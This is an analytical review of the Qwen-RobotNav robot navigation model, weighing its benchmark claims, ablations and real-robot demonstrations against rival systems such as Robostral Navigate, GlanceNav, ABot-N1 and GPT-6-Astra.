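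A language model grades each EXPRESS-Bench answer from 1 to 5, and the average becomes a percentage, so even a completely wrong answer earns 20%. Jiang and colleagues also proposed a stricter score that deducts credit when the robot's final view does not support the answer. Their system, Fine-EQA, scored 63.95 without this check and 40.55 with it. The Qwen team lists Fine-EQA at 63.95, so its own figures presumably omit the check too.

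### The results and the headline figures

The table compares the Qwen team's system with the main earlier ones, using figures from the technical report. "Steps" is the share of the permitted steps that the system used, so lower is better.

| System | HM-EQA accuracy (%) | HM-EQA steps | MT-HM3D accuracy (%) | MT-HM3D steps | EXPRESS-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph-EQA | 63.5 | 0.20 | 45.6 | 0.45 | – |
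| Memory-EQA | 61.4 | 0.40 | 43.1 | 0.41 | – |
| FAST-EQA | 69.2 | 0.65 | 50.5 | 0.52 | 68.70 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus with Qwen-RobotNav-8B | 74.1 | 0.17 | 52.1 | 0.22 | 77.66 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus with Qwen-RobotNav-8B | 76.7 | 0.15 | 54.4 | 0.19 | 79.27 |

The improvements claimed in the abstract, 10.8% on HM-EQA and 15.4% on EXPRESS-Bench, are relative gains over FAST-EQA. The absolute gains are 7.5 points over FAST-EQA's 69.2 on HM-EQA and 10.57 points over its 68.70 on EXPRESS-Bench.

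The EXPRESS-Bench gain is more impressive than it looks. Jiang and colleagues found that language models given no pictures scored 57 to 59, while people scored 84. If the Qwen team graded its answers in the same way, its system closes about four-fifths of the gap between the best score without pictures and the human score, compared with about two-fifths for FAST-EQA. A newer language model might score higher without pictures, so the true share could be lower. The system's score of 79.27 may not have been a record, because the team's table leaves out *Predict Before You Explore*, which reports state-of-the-art results on the same benchmark.

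The claim of a record on MT-HM3D is weaker. *Memory-Centric Embodied Question Answering* reports a score of 55.1 for its own system, Memory-EQA, slightly above the Qwen team's 54.4. The technical report lists Memory-EQA at 43.1. Lei and colleagues write that they used the latest reported results, so the lower figure may come from a revised version of the paper. But *FAST-EQA* (Zhang, Savaliya and colleagues, 2026) also lists 55.1 for Memory-EQA. Until somebody explains the difference, it is safer to say that the Qwen team's system beats FAST-EQA by 3.9 points than that it set a record.

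The third headline figure, "77% fewer navigation steps", compares 0.15 with FAST-EQA's 0.65 on HM-EQA. FAST-EQA is easy to beat on this measure because its designers chose accuracy over a low step count. Graph-EQA, described in *GraphEQA* (2024), already needed only 0.20, so the reduction from the previous best is 25%. On MT-HM3D, the reduction relative to FAST-EQA is 63%.

The step limit for each building is three times the square root of its floor area in square metres, so a 400-square-metre building allows 60 steps. Shares of 0.65, 0.20 and 0.15 are then 39, 12 and 9 steps. In FAST-EQA, one step can move the robot up to 3 metres. For the Qwen system, Lei and colleagues count one step for each planner decision, not for each individual movement of the robot. They add another step for each 3 metres, or part of 3 metres, beyond the first 3 in a single navigation call. A decision that sends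 the robot 10 metres therefore counts as four steps.

This makes the comparison reasonably fair on distance, but the count leaves out the work done by Qwen-RobotNav, by the model that describes the pictures, and by the separate vision tools. The lower count therefore does not show that the system uses less computation or answers sooner.

EXPRESS-Bench has a second score that, like SPL, gives less credit for longer routes. The Qwen system scores 33.96 on it and FAST-EQA 29.25. Each figure is about 0.43 times that system's ordinary score, so the gain comes almost entirely from better answers rather than more direct routes, although the Qwen team takes it as a sign of more targeted exploration.

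### How much does the navigator contribute?

The system differs from FAST-EQA in its planner, its memory and its navigator, and any of these differences could explain the higher scores. FAST-EQA uses GPT-4o, a much older model than Qwen3.6-Plus, to decide when to stop and what to answer. The answering model can greatly affect scores on HM-EQA. When Ren and colleagues fine-tuned their model to answer questions, success rose from 56.2% to 68.1% on a set of test questions. They also found that many errors occurred after the robot had seen the right object.

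In the technical report, replacing the planner, Qwen3.6-Plus, with Qwen3.5-Plus lowers accuracy on HM-EQA by 2.6 points to 74.1%, which is still 4.9 points above FAST-EQA. The report includes no run that keeps the same planner and changes the navigator, so the June results do not show how much Qwen-RobotNav contributed.

Lei and colleagues ran this missing test on HM-EQA. They kept the planner (Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, an open model), the memory and the vision tools the same and changed only what moved the robot:

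| Navigator | HM-EQA accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Random movement | 60.9 |
| Heading for the edge of explored space | 65.3 |
| StreamVLN | 69.3 |
| Qwen-RobotNav-4B | 73.3 |
| Qwen-RobotNav-8B | 74.0 |

The choice of navigator clearly affects the score. Qwen-RobotNav-8B scores 8.7 points higher than simple exploration, which ignores the planner's instructions, and 4.7 points higher than StreamVLN, which follows instructions. Those gains amount to about 44 and 24 more correct answers out of 500. Some of the lead over StreamVLN may come from the number of cameras, since StreamVLN normally uses one and Qwen-RobotNav had four in this test. The difference between the two sizes of Qwen-RobotNav is too small to interpret.

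Without a trained navigator, the system would probably not have beaten FAST-EQA's published 69.2%. Simple exploration reached 65.3% with this planner, and switching to Qwen3.6-Plus added only 2.7 points when Qwen-RobotNav moved the robot. With StreamVLN, the system would at least have matched FAST-EQA. Qwen-RobotNav therefore accounts for much of the lead on HM-EQA. Nobody has published the same test for MT-HM3D or EXPRESS-Bench.

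The software that reports back to the planner is at least as important. Lei and colleagues replaced it with a simple interface that kept no lasting notes and returned only the outcome, the robot's position and the final front view. Accuracy fell from 74.0% to 59.1%, although the planner and Qwen-RobotNav were unchanged. That is slightly below the score for random movement with the full software, which suggests that a good navigator adds little if the planner isn't given what the robot saw on the way.

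The researchers also removed parts of the software one at a time. Returning only the final view lowered the score by 5.9 points, removing the notebook and the list of open questions lowered it by 4.6, and removing the written description of each run lowered it by 4.4. Limiting the planner to one task mode lowered it by only 2.0 points, or 10 questions. This is the most direct evidence on switching modes, and it suggests a modest benefit at best. One successful run shows how switching can help. Asked how many pillows were on a lower bunk bed, the planner used route mode to look for a room with bunk beds, object mode to reach the bed, and then a short route command to get a closer view.

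Lei and colleagues also rebuilt FAST-EQA with the same Qwen3.5 planner. It scored 63.5%, 10.5 points below their own system. This gap probably overstates their lead, because the original FAST-EQA scored 69.2% with the older GPT-4o, 4.8 points below their system with Qwen3.5. Either the rebuilt version lacks something that made the original work, or FAST-EQA's prompts suit GPT-4o better.

The full system with Qwen3.6-Plus is weakest at counting. It answers 65.0% of counting questions correctly, compared with 77% to 81% for the other kinds of question. Lei and colleagues attribute this partly to overlapping pictures, which can lead the planner to count the same chair twice. A better navigator could bring the robot to a clearer view, but the planner would still have to recognise that two pictures show the same chair.

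## Trials on real robots

The Qwen team set up the 4-billion-parameter Qwen-RobotNav on a Unitree Go2 robot dog. The team tried two ways of running the model, then demonstrated it in an exhibition hall, an apartment and a building with a coffee shop.

### On a server or on the robot

In the first set-up, the robot compresses its camera images and sends them with the command to a remote server, which sends back a path. In the second, the model runs on board the robot, using an Nvidia Jetson Thor, a compact computer made for robots. To speed this up, the team stored the model's numbers in 8 bits instead of the more usual 16 and ran it with TensorRT, Nvidia's software for fast inference.

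Rounding the numbers can make predictions slightly less accurate. The team doesn't report whether that happened here, so the benchmark scores may not apply exactly to the model on the robot. AMAP shrank its later model much further for its own robot dog. According to *ABot-N1*, the part that reasons about the command has 2 billion parameters on the robot, compared with 4 billion in the design introduced at the start of the paper.

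Qwen-RobotNav takes an average of 196 milliseconds to turn a picture into a path when it runs on a server, including time on the network, and 204 milliseconds when it runs on board the robot. A robot walking at 1 metre per second covers about 20 centimetres in either case.

The on-board model may still be safer because its delay is steadier, while the server's delay depends on the network and occasionally jumps. The team plots these jumps but doesn't state a worst case. If one lasted a second, the robot would walk a metre on an outdated path.

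Suppose the robot is following somebody 1.5 metres ahead, and that person stops just after the camera has taken a picture. The model works on one set of pictures at a time, so the robot can't react until the model has finished that set and processed the next. With the model running on board, this takes about 0.4 seconds, in which the robot travels 40 centimetres at walking pace, leaving over a metre for braking. If the model ran on a server instead, a one-second jump in the delay could use up most of that margin. The Qwen team recommends on-board computing for tasks such as tracking, where timing matters most.

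*X-Nav Technical Report* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a safeguard against lost connections for a humanoid robot that gets its goals from an external computer. The computer sends a signal every 0.2 seconds, and the robot stops if it receives none for 0.8 seconds. The Qwen team describes no equivalent for the Go2, though the robot's own controller may have one.

### The exhibition hall

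The hall contained mock living rooms, medical rooms and open corridors, and the model had not trained there. The robot walked 21.78 metres from a living room to a medical room, about twice the length of an average R2R route. It was given only a written command, without a picture or coordinates of the goal.

The Qwen team somewhat overstates the hall's novelty in calling it "highly out-of-distribution", with scenes and objects absent from the training data. The mixture of rooms was unusual, but the training data includes many scanned homes, so living rooms were not new to the model. A hospital is also one of the settings listed for the generated videos.

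The team then told the robot to walk backwards, and it retraced the route to a position "closely matching" its starting point. This is surprising, because none of the movement commands or action types listed for the training data involves walking backwards. The model's output can represent such a path, since a waypoint can have a negative forward distance and an unchanged heading. But the team doesn't explain how the model learned to produce such a path, or whether other software helped.

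The team takes the return as evidence that the model can recognise landmarks and find its way back to an exact position. Walking backwards makes the recognition easier, because the robot still faces the medical room and its front camera shows much the same views as on the way out, in reverse order. Had it turned round, it would have had to recognise the furniture from the other side. The team does not give the distance between the starting point and the final position, so the precision of the return is unknown.

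Going backwards would be a good test of the adjustable camera weights, because the usual weights give the fewest visual tokens to the rear camera, which shows any obstacles in the robot's path when it reverses. A caller could raise that camera's weight for the return, but the team doesn't give the settings it used.

### The apartment and the green umbrella

The team shows four examples from the apartment, in which commands send the robot between a bedroom, a living room and a bathroom. In one, the robot had to stop at the nightstand on the left side of the bed. In another, it had to turn around before going to the living room, and it did so instead of leaving directly.

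The nightstand example tests whether the robot can tell left from right. VLN-CE can miss this mistake because it counts a run as successful if the robot stops within 3 metres of the goal, and both sides of a bed may be that close. But if the bed has two nightstands, a robot that ignores the word "left" would still choose correctly about half the time. Asking for each side ten times would show whether the robot follows the word or succeeds by chance.

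The third demonstration used the full system with the planner. A user thought they had left a green umbrella at Cotti Coffee, a coffee shop, and asked the robot to check and to note anything interesting on the way. *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* shows selected turns, each of which is one decision by the planner:

- The planner first looks around to establish where the robot is.
- Around turn 4, it picks out landmarks and decides to turn right "based on the map".
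- Around turn 7, it updates its notes and the robot starts to cross a corridor.
- Around turn 21, it notices an Alibaba logo and uses it to work out where the robot is.
- It then searches for the exact location of the shop, sends the robot there and sees a green umbrella.

The planner's answer was that there appeared to be a green umbrella at the shop. This trial is a more convincing example of useful work than following a described route, because the user gave no directions and the system had to keep track of the task over more than 20 decisions.

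The difficulty of the errand depends partly on "the map", which the team doesn't explain. The robot may have seen a floor plan on a wall, or the planner may have received or built a map. If the planner already had a map showing the shop, it had much less searching to do. The team also doesn't give the distance, the time taken or the robot's model. The published answer includes nothing interesting from along the way.

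A useful follow-up would be to repeat the trial with no umbrella or a blue one, since a system that tends to answer "yes" would pass the original test but fail this one.

### What the demonstrations can establish

These are selected successes. The Qwen team doesn't describe any failed runs or report how many attempts it made, how many succeeded, how often the robot hit something or how often a person had to step in. It still concludes that the model provides "reliable and precise" control by language.

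The demonstrations show that a model trained mostly on simulator images can work on a real legged robot with a real camera, and that the planner and the navigator can complete an errand together. This result is useful because some systems that do well in a simulator fail on real robots.

A selection of successful runs doesn't show how reliably the robot succeeds. If it succeeded in 40% of its apartment runs, the team would need only about ten attempts to collect four successes. Even four successes in four attempts would be weak evidence, since a robot that succeeds half the time would achieve that about 6% of the time.

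Rare accidents are even harder to rule out. In the VLN-PE simulator, Qwen-RobotNav fell in about 4% of runs. A real robot with the same fall rate would have a 75% chance of getting through all seven runs described here (two in the hall, four in the apartment, and the errand) without falling. A team would need about 300 runs without a fall to show with reasonable confidence that a robot falls in fewer than 1% of runs.

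A first estimate of the success rate would take much less work. At half a metre per second, the robot would cover the hall route in about 44 seconds, so 20 repetitions would take about 15 minutes of walking, plus the time to return the robot to the start.

### Teams that counted their runs

*Embodied-Navigator* (2026) has one of the clearer protocols. It tested three systems on the same 20 instructions, indoors and outdoors, with 100 runs per system. A run succeeded only if the robot stopped by itself within 1.5 metres of a measured target, without human help. A run could be discarded and repeated only if the logs confirmed an equipment fault unrelated to navigation, so failures could not be quietly dropped.

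The researchers' own system, TAMP-Nav, succeeded in 60% of runs, compared with 53% for DualVLN and 49% for StreamVLN. The researchers reported 100 runs for each system, which gives the 7-point lead over DualVLN a standard error of about 7 points, so the lead could well be due to chance.

The trials in *ScaleNav* (2026) are the most similar to the Qwen team's because they also used a Go2 in an exhibition hall. Each system made 20 runs there, 20 in a lounge and 20 in an office. StreamVLN succeeded in only 5 runs in the hall, but a video of any of those 5 might look as good as the Qwen team's demonstration. Uni-NaVid succeeded in 12 runs in the hall but only 4 in the office, so good results in one building may not carry over to another.

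Three other teams published counts. *NavRSI* (2026) and *MemVLN* (2026) used a Unitree G1 humanoid, and *Navigent* (2026) used a small wheeled robot with a depth camera.

| Trials | Runs per system | Success of the team's own system | Success of rival systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Embodied-Navigator* | 100 | 60% | 49% and 53% |
| *NavRSI* | 100 | 48% | 16% and 36% |
| *ScaleNav* | 60 | 83% | 42% and 52% |
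| *MemVLN* | 30 | 40% | – |
| *Navigent* | 30 | 90% | – |

The routes, robots and success rules differ too much for this table to rank the systems. It does show that failure is common on real robots, even in tests the developers designed. *MemVLN* also reports how many runs involved physical contact, whether or not the robot reached the goal. The Qwen team could have used the same measure in its apartment tests.

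### A hundred metres on a humanoid

X-Nav covers much longer routes than Qwen-RobotNav's hall demonstration, but its real-world missions are also demonstrations. Huang and colleagues report that a two-legged robot, the Lingxi X2, completed two runs of about 100 metres from an office lobby to a shop in a neighbouring building. They don't report how many attempts this took.

Their account of the runs is more detailed than the Qwen team's. In the first run, the robot covered 96.6 metres, 62.4 of them outdoors, in 3 minutes 24 seconds. After 9.1 metres, the operator replaced the destination with the shop and described the way there. The robot left through a glass door, waited 24 seconds for a car and pedestrians, and stopped at the shop's entrance. The second run used a planner and included moving obstacles, such as a cart and a sweeping robot. For both runs, the researchers list the robot's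 inputs and say that the operator gave one instruction and replaced it once.

The numerical results come from a digital twin, a simulated copy of the lobby made from a scan. The researchers trained one version of the model on correct routes through the lobby and another on the same routes plus corrections of the model's own mistakes. Each version made 100 simulated runs. Adding the corrections raised the share of runs ending within 3 metres of the goal from 40% to 80% and cut the number ending in a lasting collision from 52 to 3. But the share ending within 1 metre fell from 28% to 20%, which matters for a robot that has to stop at a vending machine or a door.

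They then ran the corrected model on the robot in the real lobby. It reached the vending machines, but they give no real-world success rate to compare with the 80%. A twin like this could also help the Qwen team, whose training included no such corrections. The team could test a robot hundreds of times in a copy of the customer's building before the first real run.

The real-world results in *ABot-N1* are also selected examples, which AMAP calls "qualitative". They include waiting for a green light at a crossing and following someone up stairs.

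### Use since the release

As of early December 2026, no customer or outside laboratory appears to have published results from running Qwen-RobotNav on its own robots. At the launch, Alibaba mentioned pilot tests with cloud customers, but no named customer seems to have described one since. Companies often keep pilots private, so some may be using the model without saying so.

Other research groups cite Qwen-RobotNav. Huang and colleagues include it in their benchmark table, but they copied its scores from the Qwen team's report. *Embodied-Navigator* and *ScaleNav* used older models, such as StreamVLN, for their real-robot comparisons. One reason may be that it is unclear whether outsiders can download Qwen-RobotNav.

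For Qwen-RobotNav, 李's launch report gives only the example of a Go2 finding a suitcase, with no third-party test results. It does give one for Qwen-RobotManip, Alibaba's robot-arm model. Two versions of that model took the top two places in RoboChallenge Table30, a third-party evaluation with 30 real-world tasks on four kinds of robot.

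## Results from other groups on the same routes

Since June 2026, several groups have published higher single-camera success rates on R2R than Qwen-RobotNav's 66.9%. Mistral trained its model on far more varied simulated routes, a university team trained a small model on its own mistakes, and another team used a general-purpose model that it had not trained to navigate. Qwen-RobotNav compares better with these systems on the longer routes of RxR.

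### Pointing at a spot in the image

*Robostral Navigate* (Majumdar, Sooriyarachchi, Tibi and colleagues, 2026) describes the navigation model that the French AI company Mistral published in July 2026. It is a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters that uses one colour camera. Qwen-RobotNav predicts distances in metres, but Robostral Navigate marks the furthest point of the route visible in the current image and predicts the direction the robot should face when it gets there. If the robot has to turn round first, there is no point to mark, so the model gives a distance and an angle instead, as in about 10% of its training data.

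Pointing to a spot in the image makes the model less dependent on a particular camera. A spot on the floor 3 metres ahead appears about 9 degrees below the horizon from a camera 50 centimetres above the ground and about 27 degrees below it from one at 1.5 metres. A model that points only has to find its target in the image, without allowing for this difference as a model that answers in metres must. In Mistral's system, a second network with 121 million parameters turns the spot into movement, using the newest picture and the robot's height and radius. The large model marks a new spot every two seconds, and the small one updates the path ten times a second.

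Mistral generated 2.4 million training routes in 350,000 simulated scenes, including offices, homes, shops and outdoor areas. Qwen-RobotNav's routes with written instructions come from about 60 buildings. LightNav-0 improved more from new environments than from more samples of old ones, so the variety of scenes may well explain much of Mistral's lead on R2R.

Training on so many routes would normally be slow. If each step of a 100-step run is a separate training sample with all the earlier pictures attached, the model processes 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 pictures for one run. Mistral puts the whole run into a single sequence, so the model processes each picture once. A mask hides the earlier correct movements, because the model could otherwise learn to continue the last movement without using the pictures. Majumdar and colleagues report that using a single sequence reduced training tokens by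 a factor of 22 and training time from months to days. Qwen-RobotNav couldn't use the method directly, because its adjustable memory resizes old pictures as new ones arrive.

After this stage, Robostral Navigate succeeded on 73.4% of R2R runs and 71.2% of RxR runs. Mistral then applied reinforcement learning on 35,000 tasks that the model often failed. The reward depended only on the robot's final distance from the goal, and any distance under 2 metres counted as 2, so the robot gained nothing by moving closer than that. This raised success by about 4 points, to 77.4% on R2R and 75.1% on RxR.

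Before reinforcement learning, Robostral Navigate was already 6.5 points ahead of the best single-camera Qwen-RobotNav on R2R, but 2.2 points behind it on RxR. Reinforcement learning turned the RxR deficit into a lead of 1.7 points, which is small enough that it could be due to chance. Qwen-RobotNav with four cameras still has a higher success rate than Robostral Navigate on RxR, at 76.5%.

### How far to trust Mistral's lead

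In these tests, Mistral used the simulator's own pathfinder instead of the small steering network to move the robot between waypoints. The pathfinder has a map of the walkable floor, so it can take the robot around a table that the large model missed. The scores therefore measure the large model with near-perfect local steering, which a real robot doesn't have. Qwen-RobotNav's waypoints also need software to turn them into movements, but they usually reach only about 2 metres ahead, which leaves less for a pathfinder to do. Mistral ran its complete system on two quite different robots, but reports success rates only for the simulator.

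Mistral's R2R score may also be slightly too high. The reported 77.43% is the highest score the model reached on these test routes during reinforcement learning, and if Mistral chose the final version by that score, some of its lead is luck. This probably adds no more than a point or two, and the lead over four-camera Qwen-RobotNav is 5.3 points, with a standard error of about 1.4.

It is harder to judge whether the robot followed the described route. A reward for ending near the goal does not encourage the detours that RxR commands often describe. Mistral's SPL on RxR is high, at 68.7%, but shortcuts would also raise that score, and Mistral's results table omits nDTW, which measures how closely the robot's path matches the reference path.

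Mistral used only the English part of RxR, as the Qwen team probably did too, so this shouldn't distort the comparison much.

Mistral's table also contains copying errors. It lists panoramic Qwen-RobotNav-8B on R2R with a navigation error of 3.73 metres and an oracle success rate of 72.7%. The *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* gives 3.53 metres and 78.5%. The 72.7% is the single-camera version's oracle success rate, so it was probably copied from the wrong row. Elsewhere, Mistral wrongly describes the panoramic model as using depth.

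The success rate and SPL are correct, so the errors don't affect the headline comparison, but they do change the explanation for the gap. With the wrong figure, Qwen-RobotNav seems to stop correctly almost every time it gets near the goal, and Mistral's Robostral Navigate appears to win entirely by finding the goal more often. With the correct figure, Robostral Navigate gets near the goal in 2.8 points more of the runs (81.3% against 78.5%), and the other 2.5 points of its lead come from stopping there more reliably. It has an explicit "stop" output, which Qwen-RobotNav lacks, and its reward favours ending the run once the robot is close.

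### A small model that practises its mistakes

GlanceNav, published in November 2026, is a more direct comparison in some ways. It has 4 billion parameters and one camera, and it outputs the benchmark's standard movements. Dao and colleagues trained it only on the R2R and RxR training routes. It succeeds on 71.9% of R2R runs, 5 points more than Qwen-RobotNav-4B with one camera. It succeeds on 73.6% of RxR runs, which matches the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen-RobotNav.

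The results after each training stage show where the gain comes from:

| GlanceNav after | R2R success (%) | RxR success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Copying correct routes | 52.4 | 56.6 |
| Adding corrections of its own mistakes (DAgger) | 63.7 | 67.2 |
| Adding reinforcement learning | 71.9 | 73.6 |

The reinforcement learning uses a method called Counterfactual Rewind. When a practice run starts to move away from the goal, the software records the point where the robot was closest. After the run, it returns the robot to that point and restores its memory from that moment. A program with access to the shortest path then moves the robot up to 16 times, and the model finishes the run by itself. The model is trained to imitate the corrections only if the new ending is better than the original. The reinforcement learning used only 1,000 commands. A standard form of reinforcement learning on the same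 commands reached 66.8% on R2R, so the rewinding added about 5 points there. On RxR it added only 1.2 points. The researchers suggest that the correcting program's shortest paths sometimes teach shortcuts where the command describes a detour. The same concern applies to Mistral's reward.

After training to copy correct routes, GlanceNav scored much lower than Qwen-RobotNav, which had far more data of other kinds. Practice on its own mistakes then raised GlanceNav's R2R score above Qwen-RobotNav's. Qwen-RobotNav's published training includes neither of GlanceNav's last two stages. These results are good evidence that it would gain from them, though probably by less than 20 points, since it starts from a higher score. However, GlanceNav is a narrower model that doesn't search for objects, follow people or drive. Its SPL on RxR is also lower, at 59.6%, compared with 61.5% and 63.5% for the two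 single-camera versions of Qwen-RobotNav.

### ABot-N1 and the case against a single model

ABot-N1, from Alibaba's mapping unit AMAP, also points at pixels, but it divides the work differently. A slow model with 4 billion parameters reads the command, the current pictures and some earlier ones. It writes out its reasoning and marks points in the picture, such as the target and a patch of ground where the robot can walk. A fast model with 2 billion parameters turns the reasoning, the points and the newest pictures into waypoints. AMAP used reinforcement learning to reward the slow model for points that led to successful navigation.

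*ABot-N1* argues that policies like Qwen-RobotNav, in which one network goes straight from pictures to a path, have several built-in weaknesses. They force reasoning and steering to run at the same rate. They also learn very different tasks with the same weights, so an adjustment that helps one task can harm another. Training on paths can erode the general knowledge a model needs to recognise unusual objects. When such a model fails, it is hard to tell whether it misread the command, missed the door or steered badly.

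The last of these arguments seems the strongest. If ABot-N1 marks the wrong door, a developer can tell from the marked picture that the steering was not at fault. The marked points are better evidence than written reasoning alone because the fast model steers by them, whereas a model can write a sensible explanation and still act for other reasons. Qwen-RobotNav gives a developer only eight waypoints to examine.

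The argument about speed is weaker against Qwen-RobotNav, which produces a path in about 0.2 seconds because it writes no reasoning first. For long tasks, the Qwen team adds a slow planner, so its complete system is also divided. The Qwen planner sends the navigation model a sentence and some settings, whereas ABot-N1's slow model sends a sentence and a place in the picture. Marking a pixel shows which door is meant when "Go to the door on the right" can leave it unclear, as in a hall with three doors.

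The evidence on conflicts between tasks is mixed. Other groups have found that training on many tasks usually helps, but person following, where Qwen-RobotNav is weakest, could be an exception. *See What I Need, Dream What I Want* (2026), a paper on another navigation model called RepNav, compares the systems on the single-target test. ABot-N1 follows the person properly 89.8% of the time, about the same as Qwen-RobotNav-4B's 90.0%, but it ends 90.1% of its runs successfully, compared with 77.4% for Qwen-RobotNav-4B. ABot-N1 had several cameras, while Qwen-RobotNav had one. More cameras raised NavFoM's success rate by 3.4 points and TrackVLA++'s by 4.9, so the extra cameras probably explain less than half of the 12.7-point gap in success rate.

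RepNav also does well on this test without dividing the work, reaching a tracking rate of 92.7% and a success rate of 87.1% with one camera. ABot-N1 also has trouble in crowds. When other people cross the target's path, it collides in 17.9% of runs, compared with 11.6% for its predecessor, ABot-N0. Qwen-RobotNav has no published result on that test.

AMAP reports even higher success rates of 95.4% in complex indoor scenes and 92.9% outdoors for reaching given coordinates, and 77.3% for reaching a named place such as a shop. These figures come from two benchmarks that AMAP released with ABot-N1, and Qwen-RobotNav has no comparable scores on these tasks. AMAP also claims leading performance on VLN-CE, but *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), an October study of a general-purpose model, names Robostral Navigate as the best published specialised system on R2R and Qwen-RobotNav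 as the best on RxR. Either ABot-N1 was overlooked in that study, or AMAP means that it leads only among the models it compared.

### A general-purpose model finds the way

In September 2026, Dai, Sun and colleagues gave GPT-6-Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model, two tools (*GPT-6-Astra Lights Up Embodied Navigation*). One returns the current picture from a single camera, and the other carries out a list of movements, such as six left turns and four steps forward. The model had no map, depth sensor or coordinates. It decided when to look, how far to go before looking again and when to stop.

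The researchers used 100 R2R routes in 10 buildings, a selection that many earlier studies of general-purpose models also used, and ran the model three times on each route at both medium and the highest reasoning effort. The model succeeded on 75.7% of runs at medium effort (65.6% SPL) and 81.3% at the highest (71.5% SPL). The successful runs mostly followed the described route closely, with a median nDTW of about 90%.

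When the model failed, it often ended far from the goal. In each set of 100 runs at the highest effort, 10 to 13 ended at least 5 metres away. On one route, the command included a living area with a fireplace and two white sofas. The model found a fireplace and pale seats and signalled that it had arrived, 14.5 metres from the goal. On another route, it made eight forward movements without any change in the picture, used up all 500 permitted movements and finished 35.4 metres from the goal.

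The model's results also varied between repeated runs. Over all six attempts, it completed 62 routes every time, failed 8 every time and had mixed results on 30. It completed the route with the fireplace in the other two runs at the highest effort. For a robot owner, one successful trial of a route therefore doesn't guarantee that the next will work. The Qwen team has published no repeated runs to compare with these.

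Results depend heavily on how researchers connect the model to the robot. In *How Far Can GPT-6-Astra Go?*, Dai, Wu and Zhu (2026) tested the same model at medium effort on 50 of the same 100 routes, and it succeeded on only 52%. This time the model also had a depth sensor, but separate software chose which past pictures and notes to include in each request, and each run was limited to 100 steps. An average R2R route takes about 56 movements, so the limit left little room for looking around or turning back, and 29 of the 50 runs reached it. Eight of those happened to end within 3 metres of the goal and counted as successes. If only deliberate stops count, as in the other study, the success rate falls to 36%.

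"Zero-shot" here means only that Dai and colleagues didn't train the model on navigation data themselves. They acknowledge that they can't tell whether it saw such data in its original training. OpenAI doesn't disclose the model's training data, and researchers have used the R2R routes since 2018. New routes in a building that isn't in any published dataset would be a better test.

### How much 100 routes can show

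A success rate measured on 100 routes is much less certain than one measured on all 1,839. At 81.3%, the standard error is

√(0.813 × 0.187 / 100) ≈ 0.039

or 3.9 points, so the 95% range is about 8 points either way, from roughly 74% to 89%. For Qwen-RobotNav's 72.1% on the full set, the same calculation gives about 2 points either way. Running the 100 routes three times narrows the range for GPT-6-Astra slightly, but it can't show how the model would do on the other 1,739.

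GPT-6-Astra's lead of 9.2 points over four-camera Qwen-RobotNav is a little more than twice the standard error of the difference. The lead is probably real, but its true size could be anywhere from about 1 to 17 points. At medium effort the lead is 3.6 points, which chance could easily explain. Against single-camera Qwen-RobotNav, the fairer comparison, the lead at the highest effort is 14.4 points, which is too large for chance to explain.

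The lead would also be misleading if the 100 routes were unusually easy. Two older systems that have been tested on both the 100 routes and the full set offer a rough check. According to figures collected by Dai, Wu and Zhu, ETPNav succeeded on 58% of the 100 routes and 57% of the full set, and BEVBert on 60% and 59%. The 100 routes therefore seem about as hard as the full set, at least for those systems.

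In the October study, GPT-6-Astra had access to the benchmark's training demonstrations, which Qwen-RobotNav also had. Before the test, GPT-6-Astra studied them and wrote itself notes on strategies, landmarks, when to stop and how to recover from mistakes. Its weights didn't change. With these notes, it succeeded on 80% of 100 R2R routes and 82% of 100 RxR routes. The R2R result is no better than the 81.3% without demonstrations, though the two set-ups differ and both scores are uncertain. On RxR, its 5.5-point lead over Qwen-RobotNav's 76.5% is within the margin of error.

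The researchers also allowed up to ten times the usual number of steps, and success rose to 88% on R2R and 90% on RxR. These were new runs, in which the model was told from the start that it had more steps, and by the usual limit it had already succeeded on 85% and 84%. The steps beyond that limit therefore added 3 points on R2R and 6 on RxR. The other 5 and 2 points of the increase may reflect chance, or the model may behave differently when it has more steps.

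GPT-6-Astra is much weaker on long tasks with several stages. On LHPR-VLN, a benchmark of such tasks, it succeeded on 21.1% within the usual step limit and 28.9% with ten times the steps. It sometimes lost track of its plan and wandered. The best specialised model listed succeeded on only 2.4%.

### Accuracy against speed

The table puts the main results beside the time each system needs.

| System | Cameras | R2R success (%) | RxR success (%) | Routes tested | Time |
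|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-RobotNav-4B | One | 66.9 | 71.3 | Full sets | 0.2 s per path |
| Qwen-RobotNav-8B | Four | 72.1 | 76.5 | Full sets | – |
| GlanceNav | One | 71.9 | 73.6 | Full sets | 0.1 s per movement |
| Robostral Navigate | One | 77.4 | 75.1 | Full sets | 2 s per marked spot |
| GPT-6-Astra, highest effort | One | 81.3 | – | 100 | Up to 40 min per run |
| GPT-6-Astra with demonstrations | – | 80 | 82 | 100 per set | – |

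Dai and colleagues set a limit of 40 minutes for a run, so a typical run may have been much shorter. Qwen-RobotNav could make about 12,000 predictions in 40 minutes. Dai and colleagues describe cost and delay as obstacles to practical use.

The October study estimates the cost at roughly $1 per million tokens. An episode on LIBERO-Long++, a robot-arm benchmark that GPT-6-Astra nearly solves, takes nearly an hour and about a million tokens, which would cost about $1. A navigation run may cost more or less, but a household robot that makes dozens of trips a day would be expensive to run even at a fraction of that price.

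Long pauses do no harm in VLN-CE, because the simulator waits for the model's output, but they matter on real robots. In the October study's trials with a Unitree G1 humanoid, GPT-6-Astra spent about 90% of each run reasoning. A wheeled robot with an arm completed 9 of 23 navigation and search trials (39%), compared with 80% or more in the simulator. The pauses are only one possible cause of this gap, because the tasks and the robot were also different and the model had no demonstrations.

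GPT-6-Astra's higher score doesn't make it a replacement for Qwen-RobotNav. While the large model processes one image, a person the robot is following could leave the room. A small model that responds five times a second can keep up, and it can run on the robot without a network connection. The large model suits errands in places where little moves and a wrong turn is worse than a delay. Robostral Navigate uses both a large model and a small network. The large model would be too slow to steer around a child running across a corridor, so the small network has to do that.

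GlanceNav is more accurate on R2R than Qwen-RobotNav of the same size. It took 104 milliseconds per movement on a workstation graphics card and 839 milliseconds on a Jetson AGX Orin, an older robot computer than the one in the Qwen team's trials. The hardware differs too much to tell which model would be faster on the same robot, but fast models can evidently still become more accurate.

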